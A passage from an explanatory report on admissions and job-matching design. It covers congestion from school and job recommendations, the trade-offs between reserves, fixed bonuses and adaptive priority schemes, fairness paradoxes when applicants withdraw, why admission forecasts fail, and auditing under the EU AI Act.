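The supply of seats limits any such policy, just as it limited the gains from reassigning students in the simulations by Abdulkadiroglu and colleagues. Chiang and colleagues estimated that if every student who received a recommendation followed it, the 15 programmes could take 873 of the 4,982 eligible students while keeping acceptance at 95 percent. That would be a large improvement on the 42 who matched to them in 2024–25, but more than four-fifths of eligible students would still go elsewhere. The estimate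 relies on one year's applicants, so this number could be different in another year.

### Earlier trials in New York

Simpler advice had already changed applications in New York. *Leveling the Playing Field for High School Choice*, from J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, describes a trial in 473 middle schools with more than 115,000 eighth graders. It tested several kinds of information, which differed in how families received them and how far they were customised. All of them made students less likely to apply to a high school with a low graduation rate, and less likely to rank one first.

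Chiang and colleagues explain the drawback of giving every student at a middle school the same list of programmes. If the list contains only programmes that would admit most of the students, it leaves out many of the best ones. If it includes competitive programmes, many students will apply to them and be rejected. The earlier trials dealt with this by listing about 25 programmes of varying selectivity and advising students to choose a mixture.

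Another solution is to recommend only schools that have room. *Assessing families’ responses to accurate and equitable measures of school quality*, a trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry, emailed applicants to New York middle schools about good schools with open seats. Such recommendations are much less likely to cause congestion, but they can't help a student who doesn't apply to a popular school that would admit them.

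### Recommendations across whole areas in Chile

The evidence on whether information and recommendation tools cause congestion in Chile's school choice system is mixed. Chiang and colleagues cite work by Christopher Neilson as documenting such congestion. But Allende, Neilson and Ochoa (2025), in *Spillover and Congestion Effects of Large-Scale Information Interventions*, found no harmful congestion in an experiment with 379,460 applicants.

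They designed their experiment to detect it. They divided the country's applicants into local markets based on where families lived and which schools were nearby, then offered personalised advice in randomly chosen markets. Families there received a list of schools within two kilometres and their estimated chances of admission. A separate small trial kept treated families at least half a kilometre apart, to measure the effect of advice when few neighbours received it.

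Fewer students were left without a place in the markets that received advice, and families who got no advice did not appear to be worse off. But the small trial slightly overstated the benefit, which suggests that advice works somewhat less well when many people receive it. The two accounts of Chile may therefore conflict less than they seem, although they may also concern different tools. Allende and colleagues describe their study as work in progress, and their summary doesn't give the size of these effects.

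The purpose of the advice may also explain why congestion was not a serious problem. The New York emails encouraged students to apply to high-performing programmes, many of them already full. The advice in Chile mainly helped families who risked getting no place, so it could spread applicants towards schools with room. *AI Supported Digital School Choice* (Neilson, 2026), a lecture on these tools, reports that warnings about risky applications in Chile and the United States led more families to add schools. Among those who did so because of the warning, the risk of not getting a place fell by 58 percent.

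This kind of advice can help only if applicants have suitable alternatives. Similar reports reduced the risk of getting no school place by 8 to 12 percentage points in the Peruvian city of Tacna, but had little or no effect in Manta, Ecuador. Neilson attributes the difference to fewer nearby schools and weaker WhatsApp outreach in Manta.

Better information can also narrow gaps between income groups. *Digital School Profiles, Demand, and Equity in Centralized School Choice* reports that more detailed online descriptions of schools in Chile, particularly when combined with personal recommendations, closed about 30 percent of the gap between poorer and better-off families in applications to high-performing schools. The effect on matches may be much smaller, as it was in the New York trial.

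In Chilean university admissions, too, Larroucau, Rios and colleagues (2025) found in *College Application Mistakes and the Design of Information Policies at Scale* that personalised information still raised admission rates among initially unmatched students after a larger rollout. Matteo Bobba and colleagues (2023) gave high school applicants feedback on their own academic performance and then modelled a wider rollout. Chiang and colleagues report that this study, by contrast, found that congestion could harm students' later outcomes and make those outcomes less equal.

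### Job recommendations

Job seekers compete for vacancies much as students compete for seats, so advice that helps one person may come at another's expense. Suppose 100 people are looking for work in a town with 40 vacancies, all of which employers will fill. Half of the job seekers receive advice that helps them apply sooner, and 24 of those 50 find work, compared with 16 of the other 50. A trial comparing the two halves would find that the advice raised employment from 32 to 48 percent, a gain of 16 percentage points. But only 40 people find work with or without the advice, so the gain would disappear if everyone received it.

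Advice can raise total employment if it directs people to jobs that would otherwise stay empty. If the town had ten more vacancies that nobody had noticed, recommending them could bring the number of people in work to 50. But the advice can add at most ten people to that total, so the average gain per person falls as more people receive it.

Results from Denmark fit this pattern. Steffen Altmann and colleagues (2026) gave unemployed people there online job search advice, and Chiang and colleagues report that the gains in employment and earnings shrank as more people received the advice. A small trial could therefore overestimate the value of a national programme.

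In France, Luc Behaghel and colleagues (2024) worked with the public employment service to choose recommendations that would maximise potential employment, accounting for congestion from the start. Guillaume Bied and colleagues (2021) proposed using optimal transport, a branch of mathematics, to spread job recommendations. Both approaches ration recommendations, as the New York caps do.

Spreading recommendations across jobs doesn't ensure that men and women hear about equally good ones. Suppose a man and a woman are equally qualified for two jobs, one paying €2,500 a month and the other €2,000. A system trained on past applications predicts that men will apply for the first and women for the second, so it recommends only the first to him and only the second to her. Neither job is congested and both people find work, but the woman earns €500 a month less. She might have preferred the second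 job for its hours or location, but we can't tell that from her application if she never saw the first. Showing both jobs to both people would help establish whether they apply for different jobs because of their preferences or because of the recommendations.

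## How can a rule be chosen before its applicants are known?

Schools usually publish their admission rules months before they see any applications. They know who applied last year, but not how many people will apply this year or how well they will score, and a new rule may change both. A school can choose a rule that works reasonably well for many different applicant pools or try to forecast the pool, and most will need to do some of each.

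### A reserve, a fixed bonus and a shrinking bonus

Suppose a school has 100 seats and wants about 30 students from a target group, such as children from low-income areas. It ranks applicants on an exam marked out of 100. Çelebi and Flynn (2024), in *Adaptive Priority Mechanisms*, compare three ways of favouring such a group:

- A reserve sets aside 30 seats for the group, and the school fills these first.
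- A fixed bonus adds the same number of points to the score of everyone in the group, in this case 10.
- An adaptive priority adds a bonus that shrinks as the school admits more of the group. Here it is 31 points minus 0.7 for each member admitted, which makes 10 points once the school has admitted 30.

In this invented example, the applicants outside the target group are the same every year, with one every 0.2 points from 100 down. The target group has one applicant every 0.5 points, starting from a top score of 84 in a weak pool, 91 in the expected pool and 98 in a strong pool. With no policy, the school would admit about 6, 16 and 26 of them, respectively. Cutoffs in the table are exam scores before any bonus.

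| | Weak pool | Expected pool | Strong pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve: target students admitted | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Reserve: cutoffs for target group and others | 69 and 86 | 76 and 86 | 83 and 86 |
| Fixed bonus: target students admitted | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Fixed bonus: cutoffs for target group and others | 74 and 84 | 76 and 86 | 78 and 88 |
| Adaptive bonus: target students admitted | 25 | 30 | 35 |
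| Adaptive bonus: cutoffs for target group and others | 71.5 and 85 | 76 and 86 | 80.5 and 87 |

If the forecast is right, all three produce the same class. Çelebi and Flynn prove more generally that a school certain of its applicant pool could design a reserve or a fixed bonus that no other rule would beat. The rules differ when the forecast is wrong. In the weak pool, the reserve still admits 30 target students, but the school accepts some who scored 69 while rejecting other applicants who scored 85. The fixed bonus admits more target students when they score well, but only 20 in the weak pool.

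Which result is better depends on how much the school values each extra student from the group. If u(x) is the value it places on admitting x of them, measured in exam points, the best bonus is the slope u′(x), the value of admitting one more. In the example, the school would give up 13.5 points elsewhere to admit another student from the group after admitting 25, and 6.5 points after admitting 35. With these values, the reserve and the fixed bonus each do worse than the adaptive bonus by 17.5 points in both the weak and the strong pool, a small loss of less than a fifth of a point per seat.

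The reserve and the fixed bonus do equally well here only because of the numbers chosen. Each extra target student lowers the admitted students' total score by 0.7 points more than the last one did, because each scores 0.5 points lower and displaces someone who scored 0.2 points higher than the previous student displaced. The value of an extra target student also falls by 0.7 points each time. The reserve would be better if that value fell faster, and the fixed bonus would be better if it fell more slowly. Under uncertainty, a fixed bonus is ideal only if every extra target student is worth the same to the school, and a reserve is ideal only if missing the target matters more than any difference in scores.

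Under the adaptive rule, the school gives each target applicant a bonus based on how many members of the group scored higher, then admits the 100 applicants with the highest totals. It can publish the bonuses in advance as a simple table. To set them, the school must decide what it values, but it doesn't need to predict who will apply. It would need that prediction to choose the size of a reserve or a fixed bonus. In Vietnam, which gives bonus points to university applicants from disadvantaged groups, an unexpectedly easy exam left some top scorers without a place at the university they wanted, and the system faced a public backlash.

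The adaptive rule is optimal for every fixed population D, but this result excludes the rule's effect on who applies. Another rule f might attract a better population D(f). For instance, families may find a promise of 30 seats easier to understand than a sliding bonus, and more of them might apply.

### Chicago's selective schools

Çelebi and Flynn tested the idea on records from Walter Payton College Preparatory High School, Chicago's most selective public school. The district scores applicants out of 900 and divides the city's neighbourhoods into four tiers, from the most disadvantaged (Tier 1) to the most advantaged (Tier 4). Between 2013 and 2017 it filled 30 percent of seats by score alone, then reserved 17.5 percent for each tier. The Tier 1 cutoff varied between 769 and 838, while the Tier 4 cutoff stayed between 890 and 896, so the strength of the Tier 1 pool was much harder to predict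 than that of the Tier 4 pool.

To estimate what an adaptive bonus would achieve, the economists needed to know how much the district values a balanced class. They assumed that it wants high average scores but dislikes any tier having more or less than a quarter of the seats. They then calculated how strong that dislike would have to be for 17.5 percent to be the best size for the reserves. The resulting bonus follows the same schedule for every tier, falling from 128 points when a tier has 10 percent of the seats to zero when it has 45 percent.

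For the students who applied in those five years, the adaptive bonus would have been worth as much to the district as raising the average score by 2.1 points. A perfectly balanced class with the same average score would have been worth 5.6 points, so the bonus would have recovered 37.5 percent of the loss from imbalance. A 2012 reform that raised each reserve from 15 to 17.5 percent was worth an estimated 0.9 points.

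These figures depend heavily on the assumed preferences. Under two other plausible sets of preferences, the adaptive bonus recovered only 9 to 10 percent of the loss. The bonus would also have admitted fewer students from Tiers 1 and 4 and more from Tier 3, whose applicants scored well. A district that uses tiers mainly to help the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods might reasonably reject the bonus. The claim that Chicago could do at least slightly better is better supported, because the district filled its open seats first, and Çelebi and Flynn prove that under uncertainty a reserve can be optimal only if the open seats are filled last.

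### When applicants join or leave

Applicant pools keep changing after the deadline, as people withdraw or turn down offers. Gölz, Kahng and Procaccia, in *Paradoxes in Fair Machine Learning*, consider three conditions that a rule should meet when this happens:

- If the school gains seats, nobody's chance of a place should fall.
- If an applicant withdraws and the number of seats stays the same, nobody else's chance should fall.
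- If some people leave and take their places with them, everyone else's chances should stay the same.

A school that admits the applicants most likely to be qualified meets all three. Equalised odds can conflict with the second and third. It requires groups to have the same selection rate among qualified applicants, and the same rate among unqualified applicants.

Suppose groups A and B each have ten strong applicants, who are each 90 percent likely to be qualified, and ten weak ones, who are each 10 percent likely. The school has ten seats and gives every strong applicant a 50 percent chance. The two groups are identical, so this satisfies equalised odds. Then the ten weak applicants in B withdraw. The school can't tell B's remaining applicants apart, so it gives them all the same chance, whether or not they are qualified. Equalised odds now requires qualified and unqualified applicants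 in A to have that chance too. This is possible only if the school treats A's strong and weak applicants alike, so it has to hold a lottery among all 30 applicants.

| | Before the withdrawals | After the withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| Chance for a strong applicant in either group | 50% | 33% |
| Chance for a weak applicant in A | 0% | 33% |
| Expected number of qualified students admitted | 9 | 6.3 |

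Gölz and colleagues prove that a rule satisfying equalised odds can also meet the condition on extra seats without performing any worse. Adding the third condition instead leaves only a lottery among everyone. Adding the condition on withdrawals can make a rule arbitrarily worse than the best one that satisfies equalised odds alone. They also calculated the effect on loans, using the credit scores of 174,047 people in four racial groups. Equalised odds alone reduced the number of loans going to people who would repay by less than 3.5 percent. With the condition on withdrawals added, even the most favourable estimate was little better than a lottery.

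They see this as a reason to reject equalised odds. A school that wants to keep it could promise never to withdraw an offer, which would protect people who already have one. But if enough applicants withdrew, the final class might no longer satisfy equalised odds.

Reserves can also fail the condition on withdrawals when people belong to more than one group. *Distributional Preferences for Market Design* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) describes a school with two seats, one reserved for a low-income student and one for a minority student. Four students apply. In priority order, the first belongs to both groups, the second to neither, the third only to the low-income group and the fourth only to the minority group. If the first applicant counts towards both reserves, the other seat is open and goes to the second. If the first applicant withdraws, the school needs the third and fourth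 to fill its reserves, so the second applicant loses a place because a competitor left.

The economists propose that a school state which combinations of students it prefers and derive its choices from those preferences. The school identifies the best classes it could form from its applicants. It then goes down the priority order, admitting each student who fits into one of those classes along with everyone already admitted. Suppose this school gives 2 points to a student in both groups, 1 to a minority student, 0.5 to a low-income student and 0 to anyone else, and wants the highest total. It admits the first and fourth applicants. If the first withdraws, the third takes the empty seat and the fourth keeps theirs.

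Echenique and colleagues identify the school preferences that guarantee this kind of coherence for every possible priority order. Roughly, a school must be able to move between equally good classes by swapping one student at a time, and similar swaps must remain possible when the applicant pool changes. If every school's preferences meet these conditions, deferred acceptance still gives students no reason to misreport their lists. The difficulty is political, because the school has to say openly how much weight it gives one kind of disadvantage compared with another.

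### Why forecasts of admission fail

A forecast usually starts with a model trained on past decisions. *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (Dong, Garg and Dean, 2026) explains why such a model can fail even if the rule never changes. When places are limited, an applicant's result depends on who else applies, so the same person can be accepted one year and rejected the next. The paper measures this problem in two ways.

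Instability is the largest number of existing applicants whose results can change when one more person applies. It is zero for a school that admits everyone above a fixed mark and one for a school that takes the top 100, since a strong newcomer pushes out whoever was 100th. Some rules are much less stable. Suppose a music school wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists, and has filled its spare places with bassists because it ran out of cellists. If another cellist applies, the results of three existing applicants change, because the school admits the cellist along with a violinist it would otherwise have rejected, and drops two bassists to make room.

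Variability is the number of people who might lose their place, depending on who the newcomer is. It is one for a school with a single ranking, because the lowest-ranked admitted student is always the one displaced. If a school fills half its seats by English scores and half by maths scores, variability is two. By this measure, the fixed bonus in the earlier example is the easiest of the three instruments to predict, because it produces a single ranking. Under the reserve or the adaptive bonus, a newcomer might displace either the lowest-ranked target student or the lowest-ranked of the others.

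Dong and colleagues prove that any rule with a fixed number of seats has an instability of at least one. A model that judges each applicant separately against a fixed threshold therefore can't reproduce such a rule for every applicant pool. Ranking applicants by predicted score and taking the top 100 can do so only if the school uses a single ranking. Dong and colleagues also prove that a rule which fills all its seats when it can has an instability of exactly one only if no admitted applicant ever loses their place because someone else withdraws. Rules that violate this condition are therefore harder to predict and to justify.

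They tested the theory with New York City high school applications from 2021 and 2022, covering 199 programmes and more than 200,000 applications. To isolate the effect of a changing applicant pool, they simulated each programme's rule and kept it the same in both years. They trained models on the 2021 results, then replaced the 2021 applicants with those from 2022, 10 percent at a time.

Accuracy barely fell for rules that use a single ranking, but it fell further for rules that combine two or more, such as those of programmes that fill separate lists for students with low, middle and high grades. Predictions were also less accurate for an invented rule with an instability of five than for the real rules. Predictions got worse even for people in the training data, because new competitors had changed those people's results. In another test, with fixed thresholds, the models predicted very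 badly for programmes that rank by grades, because more than half of the 2022 students were in the top grade band.

The researchers deliberately made prediction easy, so forecasts are likely to be less reliable for employers or universities that read essays and hold interviews. New York avoids part of the problem by simulating its published rules instead of training a model on past results. The city still has to make assumptions about who will apply, so capping recommendations matters when it advises families.

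### Planning without knowing what people want

Predicting a reform's effects also requires knowing which schools families would choose under the new rule, and their lists may not reveal this. In *Robust Counterfactuals in Centralized Schools Choice Systems*, Li and Mourifié (2025) infer only the comparisons between schools that the evidence supports, instead of guessing each student's full order of preference. They then calculate the whole range of results consistent with those comparisons.

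Suppose a student lists programmes B and C, in that order, and gets into C. Her scores were also high enough for D, but not for A or B. If students sometimes leave programmes out but list the rest in their true order of preference, she prefers B to C. If she also attends the best programme open to her, she prefers C to D. These assumptions don't show how she ranks A, which she may have omitted because she had no chance of getting in. If a reform would open A to 40 such students, and A has room for them, anywhere from 0 to 40 would enrol. Further assumptions can narrow this range, for example that students don't leave out a better programme they think they could get into.

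In a national system, each student's choice affects everyone else's chances, which makes the range hard to calculate. Li and Mourifié first run a version of deferred acceptance that gives upper and lower limits for each programme's new cutoff. These limits rule out most combinations of students and programmes, reducing the number of unknowns in their application by about 98 percent.

They applied the method to university admissions in Chile, where exams typically make up 60 to 80 percent of an applicant's score and school grades the rest. Men do better on most of the exams, and women tend to have better grades. The economists considered giving more weight to grades, or scoring each applicant's exams relative to those of applicants of the same gender. Either reform could narrow the gender gap in admissions to science and technology programmes, mainly among high-scoring students. Scoring by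 gender would give a man and a woman with identical exam marks different scores, which is harder to defend than changing the weights. The ranges allow for uncertainty about what students want, but not for people who would prepare differently or apply for the first time because of the reform.

Another approach is to choose the rule that does best on average over many simulated applicant pools. *Sequential Cohort Selection under Uncertainty* (Yiepnou and Dimitrakakis, 2025) describes a university that does this in four steps.

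1. Use past records to build one model that generates realistic applicant pools and another that predicts how admitted students will perform.
2. Simulate many pools, and apply a trial policy to each.
3. Adjust the policy in whichever direction raises the average benefit, and repeat.
4. After each admissions round, update both models with the new data.

The admission policy maximises the expected benefit from the students' results minus the cost of teaching them, averaged over simulated applicant pools. In a simulation based on real admissions data, policies that adapted each year did substantially better than fixed ones.

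The method penalizes each admission instead of capping the total, so a school with 100 seats could make too many offers if its applicant pool is large. The probability of each pool, P(x), also doesn't depend on the rule. A school that expects the rule to affect who applies would therefore need a separate set of simulated pools for each rule it is considering.

Averages can also hide important differences between instruments. If the weak, expected and strong pools in the first example are equally likely, all three instruments admit an average of 30 target students. The school should therefore also compare their results in the worst plausible pool, and decide in advance what result it would accept.

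### Auditing a rule before and after it takes effect

None of these methods can reliably predict how people will respond to an untried rule. An audit should therefore begin before the school announces the rule and continue after applicants have had time to react.

1. **Record the eligible population.** For each group, count the people who are eligible, who apply, who receive an offer and who enrol. If the new rule changes the entry conditions, include anyone it would newly exclude.
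2. **Model the responses.** For each rule under consideration, write down a range of plausible pools, including one in which the people the rule is meant to help don't apply and one in which other families leave. Reject any rule that does well only with last year's applicants.
3. **Test in stages.** Run the rule on old applications first, then introduce it in randomly chosen schools or areas, as Chile did when it expanded PACE. Where applicants compete for the same places, choose whole areas, to capture the effect on competitors.
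4. **Measure again after deployment.** Repeat the counts for several years, since changes in preparation and house moves take time to appear. Decide beforehand which results would lead the school to change the rule.

At the fourth step, the school should separate the rule's direct effect from the effect of people's responses to it. Suppose the school in the first example had no policy, introduced the fixed bonus, and then received the strong pool.

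| | Target students admitted |
|---|---|
| Old rule, old applicants | 16 |
| New rule, old applicants | 30 |
| New rule, new applicants | 40 |

Of the 24 extra students, 14 are due to the bonus itself and 10 to the change in the pool. The school can't assume that the bonus caused that change, because the group's scores might have risen anyway. It can compare them with the group's scores in areas that have not yet adopted the rule.

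In the European Union, some of this monitoring will become a legal duty. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems as high-risk if they decide who gets into schools and universities or assign students to them. It does the same for systems that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 legislators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027.

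Developers will have to manage risks, examine their data for bias, and design systems that people can oversee. Schools and employers that use the systems will have to assign trained staff to oversee them, monitor their performance, and tell applicants that they are using AI. Before first use, public bodies will also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights, including which groups the system is likely to affect. Schools and employers must keep the system's logs for at least six months, but an audit that compares one year's admissions with the next requires records kept for longer.

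Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned most AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education, which restricts some kinds of interview software. When EU data protection law allows a fully automated decision that significantly affects an applicant, it generally gives the applicant the right to ask for a human review.

The AI Act's definition of AI generally excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A district that runs deferred acceptance on published priorities may therefore have no duties under the Act, while one that ranks students with a predictive model probably will. The Act also does not explicitly require anyone to count the people who were eligible but didn't apply, so an organisation could comply fully and still not know whom its rule had deterred.
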